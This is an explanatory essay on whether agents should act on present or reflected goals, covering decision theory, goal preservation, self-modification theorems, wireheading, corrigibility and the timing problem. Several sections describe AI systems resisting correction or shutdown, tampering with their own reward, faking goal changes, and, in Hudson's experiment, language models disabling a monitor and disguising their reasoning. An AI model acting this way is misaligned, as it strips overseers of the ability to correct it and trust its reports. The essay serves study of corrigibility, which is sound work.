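# Should an agent act on its present goals or on the goals it would hold after unlimited reflection?

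## What does it mean for reflection to change an agent's goals?

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but also an organisation or some machines. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, judge an agent's actions by what it believes and wants. But someone who thinks longer about her life, learns more or becomes a parent may come to want things she does not want now, and a computer program that can edit its own code might give itself new goals. An agent that foresees such a change can judge its present actions by its current wants or by its future ones, and the best action may depend on which it uses.

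Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes the most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) starts from his own struggle, lasting over a decade, with whether to adopt a child. He struggled partly because he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends. At the time of writing, his own ranking was the reverse, and he did not know whether to choose by that ranking or by the one he might acquire. Another possibility is that a rational agent follows the desires it would have if it had thought everything through, even if it never will.

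### Goals, means and expected utility

A goal here is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a means is something it wants because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and holds a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. She wants to mix the contents with tonic. If she learns what is in the bottle, she will no longer want to mix it with tonic, but she will still want a gin and tonic.

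A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates where these numbers might come from with a traveller choosing a holiday, who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. Bangkok's number depends on the odds at which she is indifferent between a sure trip there and a gamble between the other two cities. If the gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's number is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

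That sum is the expected utility of the gamble: the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For any action *a* and possible states of the world *s*, the general formula is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where P is the agent's confidence that *s* will hold if it does *a*, and U is how much it values ending up in *s* having done *a*. Expected utility theory tells the agent to choose an action for which this number is highest.

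John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, each outcome can be given a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. First, the agent can compare any two gambles. Second, its preferences never run in a circle. Third, it will accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, to get something better. Fourth, mixing the same prize, at the same odds, into two gambles never reverses its preference between them. An agent can meet all four conditions whatever outcomes it prefers.

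An agent's utilities convey only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. The number for 20°C is twice the number for 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale. Similarly, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives a function that describes the agent equally well.

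### Five things called reflection

Reflection is any process of thinking, learning or imagining by which an agent examines its goals and may revise them. It includes at least five processes, only some of which clearly change the things an agent wants for their own sake.

By itself, learning facts changes an agent's means to its goals, as in the petrol case. Some apparent changes of goal are also just changes of means. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and that on Monday a friend asks which to deliver on Friday. He should ask for chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating throughout the week and only the flavour that provides it changes. A fact can set off a deeper change, as when someone learns how farmers keep hens and begins to care about hens. But another person may learn the same fact and remain unmoved, so the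 new concern is more than the new belief.

Drawing out implications works much like learning facts, except that the agent needs no new evidence. A mother who wants to treat her children equally may work out that the will she has drafted favours the eldest. She then stops wanting that will but still wants to treat them equally. When a goal is vague, the agent may be uncertain what the goal is or what it implies (value uncertainty), and it is disputed whether further thought then discovers a goal or replaces it.

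Removing inconsistencies can change the goals themselves. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B and B for C, then pay a little to get A back. It approved each step but has lost money, and the cycle can repeat. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The argument shows that the agent should give up some preference, but not which one. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* describes a case in which consistency itself might be given up. A stranger demands five dollars and makes a very implausible threat of enormous harm. Multiplying the tiny probability by the size of the harm favours paying. One must give up the multiplication, the conviction that one should not pay, or the demand for consistency, and the paper ends up treating consistency as the weakest of the three. So when things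 an agent wants for their own sake conflict, removing the inconsistency will change a goal, but how it changes is partly open.

New experiences can alter goals. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "personally transformative" when, as Pettigrew summarises her, it changes a person's values. Parenthood is the usual example. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and the finished book would fall short of the new ones. She will regret her choice whether she writes the novel or not.

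The remaining process is self-modification, in which an agent deliberately changes its own goals, reasoning or way of choosing. People can change their own goals only indirectly. Giang, another example from Pettigrew's book, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending time with a friend whose balance between the two he admires, so that her influence will change his values. A program with access to its own code could change its goals directly.

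### Which successors would an agent approve of?

An agent that can modify itself has to consider which later versions of itself it would accept. It is reflectively consistent in some feature, such as its goals or its way of choosing, if it approves of a successor or later self that shares the feature, though it may also approve of ones that don't. It is reflectively stable in that feature if it approves only of those that share it.

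The standard illustration is the satisficer, which Schmidtz (1992) defines as an agent that settles for any alternative it considers satisfactory. Byron's *Introduction* credits the idea to Herbert Simon. An optimizer, or maximizer, instead chooses an alternative that ranks at least as high as any other. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, a satisficer is reflectively consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer, expecting the result to be good enough. But it is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer, whose results it expects to be good enough as well.

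A satisficer's reflective consistency has exceptions. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong 2011) argued that a self-improving satisficer may find it easiest to reach its target by becoming a maximizer, and a reader who signs as BruceyB supplied a case in which it has to. Sally the satisficer wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. She enters a game that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to 9. Her own standard therefore requires her to become a maximizer. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong 2017) accordingly denies that satisficers are always reflectively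 consistent.

Other readers objected that the result depends on how a satisficer is defined. If Sally's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, ten are worth no more to her than nine, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a capped utility function. Another objection was that Sally need not rewrite herself if she can choose a whole plan before the toss, since she can plan to refuse the nine. So the satisficer example holds for an agent that judges one move at a time against a fixed threshold.

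It matters whether an agent changes its goal or only its way of choosing. When Sally becomes a maximizer, she changes how she chooses but still wants paperclips. Yudkowsky illustrates a stable goal with an agent that wants only to maximize paperclips and so tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. This stability is little reason to favor the goal. Stability in goals leads to goal preservation, which means acting so that one's future self keeps one's current goals.

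*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* considers a leader who is about to retire and must appoint a successor without knowing what choices the successor will face. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same results as the leader in every situation that might arise, the leader appoints that candidate or one who would lead to the same results. The paper's theorem is that an agent whose choices depend only on the gambles on offer is stable in this sense exactly when it maximizes expected utility. The theorem restricts how a stable agent chooses but doesn't determine its goals.

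### Four standards for a rational action

Orthodox decision theory does not say which utility function to use when an agent has several over time. It assumes, as Pettigrew observed in a project description for the University of Bristol, that what we value does not change. At least four standards could fill the gap:

- **Current goals**, those the agent holds when it chooses.
- **Later goals**, those the agent will in fact have, for instance when it feels the effects of the choice.
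- **Reflected goals**, those the agent would hold after ideal or unlimited reflection, whether or not it ever reflects. This standard needs an idealization, a specified improvement of the agent, such as more information, better reasoning or more coherence, that is meant to yield the reflected goals.
- **A weighted mixture** of some or all of these.

Much of the philosophy of action assumes the current-goals standard. In the petrol case, one theory is that the drinker ought to do what would best satisfy her present desires given her beliefs. On a rival theory, she ought to do what would best satisfy them given the facts. The theories differ on whether she ought to drink, but both rely on her present desires. Defenders of value-based theories reject both, arguing that if a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, it does not follow that he ought to press the button. They may think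 that none of the four standards fully settles what an agent ought to do, but they can still ask which of an agent's own goals should guide it.

The goals an agent later holds may differ from the goals it would hold after reflection, though the two are easy to confuse. Aneri, in Pettigrew's book, is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity somewhat more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her current values. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, but people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity so highly that the work would suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. These later goals need not be her reflected goals, because she would have acquired them without thinking anything through.

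The following case distinguishes the standards. Feral goats are eating rare plants on a nature reserve. The reserve's manager now values the number of species there for its own sake, but after ideal reflection she would value the welfare of individual animals instead. Option A is to shoot the goats. Option B is to keep them all and provide winter fodder and a vet. Option C is to give them contraceptives, so that the herd shrinks slowly and a few of the plants die out in the meantime. The scores are invented. Each option is certain to lead to its result, so the scores are also expected utilities.

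| Option | Current goals (number of species) | Reflected goals (welfare of individual animals) |
|---|---|---|
| A: shoot the goats | 10 | 2 |
| B: keep and care for the goats | 4 | 9 |
| C: limit births | 7 | 7 |

The manager should choose A if she acts on her current goals, under which A scores 10, C scores 7 and B scores 4. She should choose B if she acts on her reflected goals, under which B scores 9, C scores 7 and A scores 2. If she gives the two sets of goals equal weight, C scores highest. The goals she later holds depend on what happens to her. A will be best by those goals if she retires with her outlook unchanged, and B will be best if she actually does the reflecting. If years of pressure from donors leave her caring only about visitor numbers, neither set of scores will apply.

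The conflict depends on her valuing the number of species for its own sake. If she had cared about it only because she thought variety kept the reserve's animals healthier, a good survey of animal health could have settled the matter. The conflict also depends on the first column leaving out her attitude to her other selves. Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that a person's present utilities already include how much consideration she wants to give to her values at other times. Pettigrew answered by separating local values, which change over a life, from the decision-making values a person should use when she chooses. The table lists only local values, and the question is how decision-making values should depend on them.

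Mixing the two columns requires comparing their scales, which choosing by a single column does not. The table assumes that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, an assumption that a later section examines. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives a reason for caution, which is that two travellers can share every preference about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff even if one would be thrilled to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Multiplying the manager's welfare column by ten doesn't change how well it describes her reflected goals, and B still ranks first, but the equal mixture now picks B instead of C.

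## Why would an agent protect the goals it has now?

An agent that judges its actions by its current goals will usually want to keep those goals. If it gives them up, its later self will work towards something else, and the result will normally be worse by the agent's current standard. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the tendency to preserve the system's utility function.

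### Omohundro's argument and Gandhi's pill

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro begins with systems that can rewrite their own software. Such a system has a strong reason to improve itself, because it would benefit from a faster algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and the system might then behave badly by its present standard. It will therefore want to understand itself in detail before it changes anything. It will also want to state its goals explicitly, so that the changes its later versions make to themselves serve its present goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. Similarly, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers as well,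 because it would then play less chess.

In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that if Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, which he now regards as bad. Keeping his present goal is a means of protecting the possible victims, so he need not value his peaceful character for its own sake.

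The argument has four premises:

1. The agent compares its options by how well their expected results satisfy its current goals.
2. It foresees that if its goals change, its later self will act on the new ones.
3. Its current goals concern things that its later self will affect, and a self with the new goals would serve the current ones less well.
4. By the current goals, the change brings no other benefit large enough to make up for this loss.

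If all four hold, the agent will reject the change. Under the first premise, Gandhi cannot count the satisfaction he might take in killing after swallowing the pill. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) defend this premise in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* with the example of a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine needs some way to compare the two goals, and since it has not switched yet, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to. The old goal would probably lead to more.

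The other premises can each fail. If Gandhi thinks the pill is an aspirin, the argument gives him no reason to refuse it. An agent that cares only about how this afternoon's picnic goes has no reason to mind what it will want next year. The fourth premise depends on the circumstances and exactly what the agent wants. In a forum post, erratio asked whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. He may have reason to take it if he wants as few people as possible to die, but not if he wants above all never to kill anyone himself.

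The argument protects whatever goals an agent has. If the manager of the nature reserve could choose to start valuing animal welfare before she dealt with the goats, she should refuse. The change would lead her to keep the goats, which scores 4 by her current goals, while shooting them scores 10. But if she had valued animal welfare from the start, she would have had an equally good reason to refuse the opposite change.

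### Three ways to value a future in which one has changed

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever information the environment returns. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each number by a discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so that earlier utility counts for more, and then adds up the results.

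In Everitt and colleagues' model, an action consists of what the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. An agent that selects the one it already has leaves itself unmodified. The model deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do by letting the agent make any modification at any time. If an agent with unlimited opportunities refrains from harmful modifications, one with fewer opportunities will too.

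They then define three ways for the agent to value an action at step *t*. Below, *h*(*k*) is the history through step *k*, *u*(*t*) is the agent's current utility function, and *u*(*k*+1) is the one it will have selected by the end of step *k*. Each sum runs over *k* = *t*, *t*+1, *t*+2 and so on.

- **Hedonistic value** = the expected total Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*(*k*+1)[*h*(*k*)], if the current policy goes on choosing the actions.
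- **Ignorant value** = the expected total Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*(*t*)[*h*(*k*)], if the current policy goes on choosing the actions.
- **Realistic value** = the expected total Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*(*t*)[*h*(*k*)], if the policies that the agent adopts along the way choose the actions.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function throughout. An ignorant agent assumes that modifying itself won't change how it behaves, while a realistic agent foresees how its modified self will behave.

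Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility at each step is the latest reward. A bug in the interface also allows the agent to type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

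We can use invented numbers to illustrate how each agent would evaluate the command. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step if it leaves itself alone. Its expected total is then 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6. Suppose also that the command would leave the present step's reward at 0.6 but lower the average reward to 0.1 afterwards, because all moves would be equally good by the agent's new utility function and it would type more or less anything.

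| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Behaviour it predicts after the command | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Unchanged | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Changed | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent gives itself the command, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses.

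### The theorems and their proofs

Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent achieves the highest possible hedonistic value by always setting its utility to 1. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 per step, so the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. An agent that always sets its utility to 1 reaches this maximum. The theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts its changed behaviour, so foresight alone would not prevent the modification. The modified agent may not care whether anyone shuts it down, but in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and people may find it hard to shut down.

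Theorem 15 states that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they select at one step. In the proof, Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the environment's responses nor the agent's utilities depend on which modifications the agent has made. A modification could then matter only by changing the agent's later behaviour, and an ignorant agent ignores that effect. So it has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful modification. Everitt and colleagues even count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock that damages its computer, and an ignorant rover would see no harm in the damage to its future choices.

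If an agent's first policy maximizes realistic value, then every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function (Theorem 16). The proof starts with the first policy, which chooses well by assumption. Suppose the policy at some step still chooses well, and one possible successor would act worse than the original policy after some percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected value, by the original utility function, than readopting the original policy. A policy that chooses well will therefore not select that successor. So the next policy also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

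The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as making its code run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one best policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers all the best policies of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties between them. The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's own choices produce, so a later policy might choose badly in situations the agent should never reach.

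In the chess example, the theorem explains why a realistic agent would not rewrite its utility function, but it does not rule out hacking the chess program to report high rewards even when the agent is losing. Omohundro discusses a similar problem called wireheading, named after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. A chess robot can raise its utility by changing its internal count of games won if its utility is that count, but not if its utility depends on the games it actually wins. Miller and colleagues conclude that a wireheading agent still has its original goal, and that its designers were wrong about what that goal was. Goal preservation therefore protects the goal an agent actually has, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

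### The theorem assumes the current-goals standard

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the total utility it can expect according to its original utility function. A realistic agent maximizes the same quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". They do need to prove that the agent will not replace itself with a later self that does badly on this measure, but their proof does not show that the original utility function is the right one to use.

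The proof would work equally well with another fixed utility function. Suppose we scored the reserve manager by her reflected goals. She would score 2 if she protected her current concern for the number of species and shot the goats, and 9 if she let her goals change. An agent that judged every choice by its reflected utility function, and foresaw its own behaviour, would avoid successors that departed from that function. Theorem 16 shows what follows from adopting a standard and holding to it, so someone who doubts the current-goals standard can still accept the theorem in full.

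Theorem 14 does count against one rival standard, which judges an action by the goals the agent will in fact have later. Under this standard, an agent that can choose its later goals should make itself extremely easy to please. But the chess agent's reflected goals are those it would have after a specified improvement in its information or reasoning, and it cannot change them by typing a command. The failure of hedonistic agents is therefore not evidence against reflected goals. None of the three theorems shows that an agent that simply drops a goal has broken a rule of rationality.

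Everitt and colleagues assume that the original utility function captures what the designers want. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more, the agent may have reason to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, so it doesn't cover an agent that might make mistakes when modifying itself.

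### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Omohundro named three exceptions to goal preservation, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. An agent might have a goal about the stored function itself, such as wanting it to have the value zero. Storage might take so many resources that the agent does better to delete parts it does not expect to use. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to deter an opponent. He considered the first two unlikely and credited the third to Carl Shulman.

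Miller and colleagues develop the case of revenge into a general account. They hold that a rational artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad intelligence comparable to or beyond a human's, should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. Three conditions account for most such cases:

1. The AGI expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function.
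2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The second and third conditions explain how the first can hold. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. It would rather have her kindness and give the reward than have no kindness and give nothing. But once she has been nice, it has no further reason to give the reward, and if Alice foresees this she will be mean. The AGI would do better if it could give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises in a way Alice could see. Similarly, when two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that could not bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80, though two such agents would get nothing.

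Changing its goals to favour honesty can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it cannot tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak and will destroy it. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields. If we assign made-up losses of 10 for the castle and 2 for a raid, the honest AGI has an expected loss of 5, while the one that can lie loses 2.

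In one of these examples, an AGI that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it openly makes itself horrified by green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that what the environment returns to the agent does not depend on the agent's modifications, whereas Alice changes her behaviour because she can see one. The disagreement with Omohundro is also limited. An agent that changes its goals to win Alice's trust still judges the change by its old goals, so the first premise of the goal-preservation argument still holds and only the fourth fails. Miller and colleagues direct their challenge mainly at Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can accompany more or less any final goal. They reject a strong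 form of the thesis, which says this is true in every environment, because a more intelligent agent may see more reason to change its goals.

A series of such changes can leave an agent opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and, to build trust, both change their goals to value the two products equally. They then meet a more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared goals the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants paperclips gone, although it approved each change by the goals it had at the time. It could have prevented this if, when it made the first change, it had also made itself averse to any later change that its original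 goals would reject. But this safeguard might have made the alliance less attractive to the thumbtack maximizer.

Other factors limit how often an agent would use this strategy. A good reputation can sometimes make promises credible without any change of goals. An agent would also serve its old goals better by faking the change, or by making it and hiding a mechanism that later restores the old goals. Other agents will suspect this and demand evidence, which makes changing less valuable. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else also has little need for their goodwill. By contrast, Miller and colleagues expect that AGIs that must compete fiercely to survive would give up nearly all of their original goals, unless they could agree to limit the competition.

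### Goals that allow others to change them

A designer may instead try to build an agent that does not protect its goals. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes made through designated channels, such as a shutdown command from its developers. He offers a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one.

Simple incentives to accept shutdown tend to go wrong. In Hudson's main example, an agent on a grid of tiles wants to reach a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. An ordinary agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent makes the detour. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it has reason to trigger them on purpose.

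Hudson's solution first gives the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost. The button then becomes pointless, because pressing it takes time and refusing does not. Next, each action earns the value that the original goal would have given it if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it really refuses. Finally, the agent receives a small bonus δ (delta) for accepting. In symbols,

new reward for an action = *Q*(the same action, with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

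where *Q* is the expected total under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it selects an action and cares about no later reward. It still plans ahead, because *Q* already includes the long-term results that the original goal would count.

With invented values for the grid and a bonus of 0.1, the calculation is as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
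| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight under either goal, but it refuses updates under the original goal and accepts them under the transformed one. Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible as long as the original goal does not value its own survival for its own sake. If the world also responds to the agent's actions in the same way under either goal, the agent with the transformed goal does as well by the original goal as an agent that has the original goal, until someone requests an update. The transformed goal also gives the agent no reason to tamper with its own goals, since the agent receives each reward before any tampering could take effect.

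Hudson's agent doesn't try to preserve its goals because the third premise is false for it. Its reward depends on a prediction of what would happen if it refused updates, so the goals its later self will actually have don't affect that reward. This is compatible with Omohundro's claim that drives appear unless someone counteracts them. But an agent that already had the original goal would have reason to resist the change to a corrigible one, which in the example would lower its expected total from 10 to 6. The designer therefore has to install the corrigible goal before the agent is able to resist.

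Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, which he asked to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the prompt gave the transformed version of that goal. They tried to disguise their reasoning 0.1% of the time with the transformed goal, down from 17.3%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as one would expect if the transformation changes only an agent's attitude to correction. The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but Hudson did not train them to have one. He did train agents on transformed goals in simpler grid experiments, and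 those agents usually behaved as intended.

With this method, an agent may still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block a shutdown request as a side effect of doing something else. It may also build new agents that resist correction. Hudson extends the transformation to penalize this, but the extension assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents.

### Do capable agents have fixed goals?

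The goal-preservation argument assumes an agent that already has a definite goal and judges everything by it. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether a highly capable agent must have such a goal. In the usual picture, which he calls a "wrapper", a single fixed goal controls all of the agent's abilities, and nothing the agent learns or does can change that goal. He accepts that an agent with a wrapper would resist attempts to change its goal, but that resistance does not explain why natural selection or AI training would produce a wrapper.

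His main evidence is human beings, who became far more capable than other apes even though their goals often change. People often permit or even welcome these changes. A person can plan a chess game, a career or a shopping trip without checking every plan against one permanent goal. He sees no reason an AGI could not be similar.

One reader argued in the discussion of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* that unstable goals tend to become stable. The reader imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or otherwise secure her human goals. Or the two may agree to merge into one agent whose goals are a compromise, because both lose if one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off. At any moment, Alice thinks some stable goal would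 be best, though her two selves disagree about which.

The werewolf case plausibly explains how goal preservation could begin without a fixed goal. The explanation works best when an agent's goals conflict sharply and it can foresee and control its later self. Another reader suggested that in milder cases an agent may adopt new values because of the ones it already has. For example, someone may find that her everyday rules against stealing and killing give her little help in choosing a charity. She tries out utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much total welfare as possible, and looks for cases where it conflicts with her old rules. She may then amend it, restrict it to questions such as charity, or reject it. She makes this decision using her current values, as the first premise requires, but she can end up with a value she did not have before.

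Another reply was that many arguments about advanced AI do not need a fixed goal, since a mind whose aims kept shifting would still want resources and other things useful for most aims. Even if so, this does not show that such a mind would protect its goals. People provide some evidence that it might not. Many people expect that having children or changing careers will change what they care about, and do it anyway, even when they could easily avoid it. Some may already want to become different, in which case the change serves their current goals. Others may be judging by more than their current goals.

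## Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Someone who gives up a goal, knowing that she will then stop pursuing it, may be acting wrongly or harming herself, but it is less clear that she is reasoning badly about means and ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that she is not. They think goal preservation should be dropped from the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that rational agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying alive and gaining resources.

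### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's final goals are. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
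2. While the agent still has a goal, it can take every means the goal requires, and keeping the goal is not one of them.
3. Once the agent has given up the goal, it cannot neglect the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has it.
4. So at no moment does giving up a goal make the agent means-irrational.

Because of this timing problem, the paper concludes that means-rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In online discussion of the paper, Southan accepted the weaker claim that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes the agent more likely to achieve that goal.

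The argument also does not predict that advanced AI systems will drop their goals. A system might keep them because its designers made them impossible to change, or because it cares about them as people care about their deepest commitments. Southan argues that these explanations need assumptions about the particular agent. An agent may also have other kinds of reasons to keep a goal. He imagines that the last human on earth gives up the goal of having consistent values. If consistency made her life go better, she has made a mistake about her own good, but not about means.

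### The reserve manager under two rules

Suppose the manager of the nature reserve will deal with the goats on Tuesday, and on Monday she can replace her concern for the number of species with a concern for animal welfare. She knows she will shoot the goats if she keeps her present goal and care for them if she changes it. Shooting the goats scores 10 by her present goal and would score 2 by the new one, while caring for them scores 4 by her present goal and would score 9 by the new one.

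One rule requires an agent to take the means to the goals she has. Another requires her to maximize expected current utility over the whole future, which means judging everything that will follow from a choice by the utility function she has when she makes it.

| What the manager does | Take the means to the goals you have | Maximize expected current utility |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday, she changes her goal | Permitted | Forbidden, since it leads to 4 instead of 10 |
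| On Tuesday, with the new goal, she cares for the goats | Required | Required, since it scores 9 and shooting scores 2 |
| On Monday, while keeping the old goal, she sends away the marksmen she will need | Forbidden | Forbidden, since the best option left scores 7 instead of 10 |

The verdicts differ only when she changes her goal. Southan and colleagues agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means it needs. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because it will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs.

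The exception makes the order of events important. Suppose the manager can shoot the goats only if she signs a permit by noon on Monday. If she drops her goal at eleven and lets the deadline pass, she doesn't violate the first rule. If she lets the deadline pass and drops the goal at one, she does, because she neglected a necessary means to a goal she still had. In both cases the goats stay and eat the plants, and she violates the second rule. Southan and colleagues could accept this difference, since on their view an agent has no obligation toward a goal it no longer has.

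### When does the mistake happen?

One critic argues that the mistake happens when the agent decides to let the goal go. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She knows this but decides not to press it. At that point she still wants the wall to be blue, so she is passing up something she needs to do to achieve her goal. On the second day she neglects nothing, because she no longer wants the wall to be blue.

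Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They answer that Marian never fails to achieve a goal while she still has it. The critic replies that means-rationality depends on whether Marian takes the necessary means while she has the goal, not on whether she achieves it. A careful painter whose wall collapses has failed without being irrational, while one who forgets to buy paint has made a mistake even if a neighbour happens to give her some.

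This reply is convincing when the agent makes the decision some time before losing the goal. On the "wide-scope" account of instrumental rationality, an agent should not intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and yet not intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. If Marian dropped her goal at the moment she decided not to press the button, she would never be in this combination. But she keeps the goal for the rest of the first day, while believing that she must press the button to achieve it and not intending to press it. To excuse her, Southan and colleagues need their exception for goals. The critic denies that what she will want on the second day affects what her goal requires on the first.

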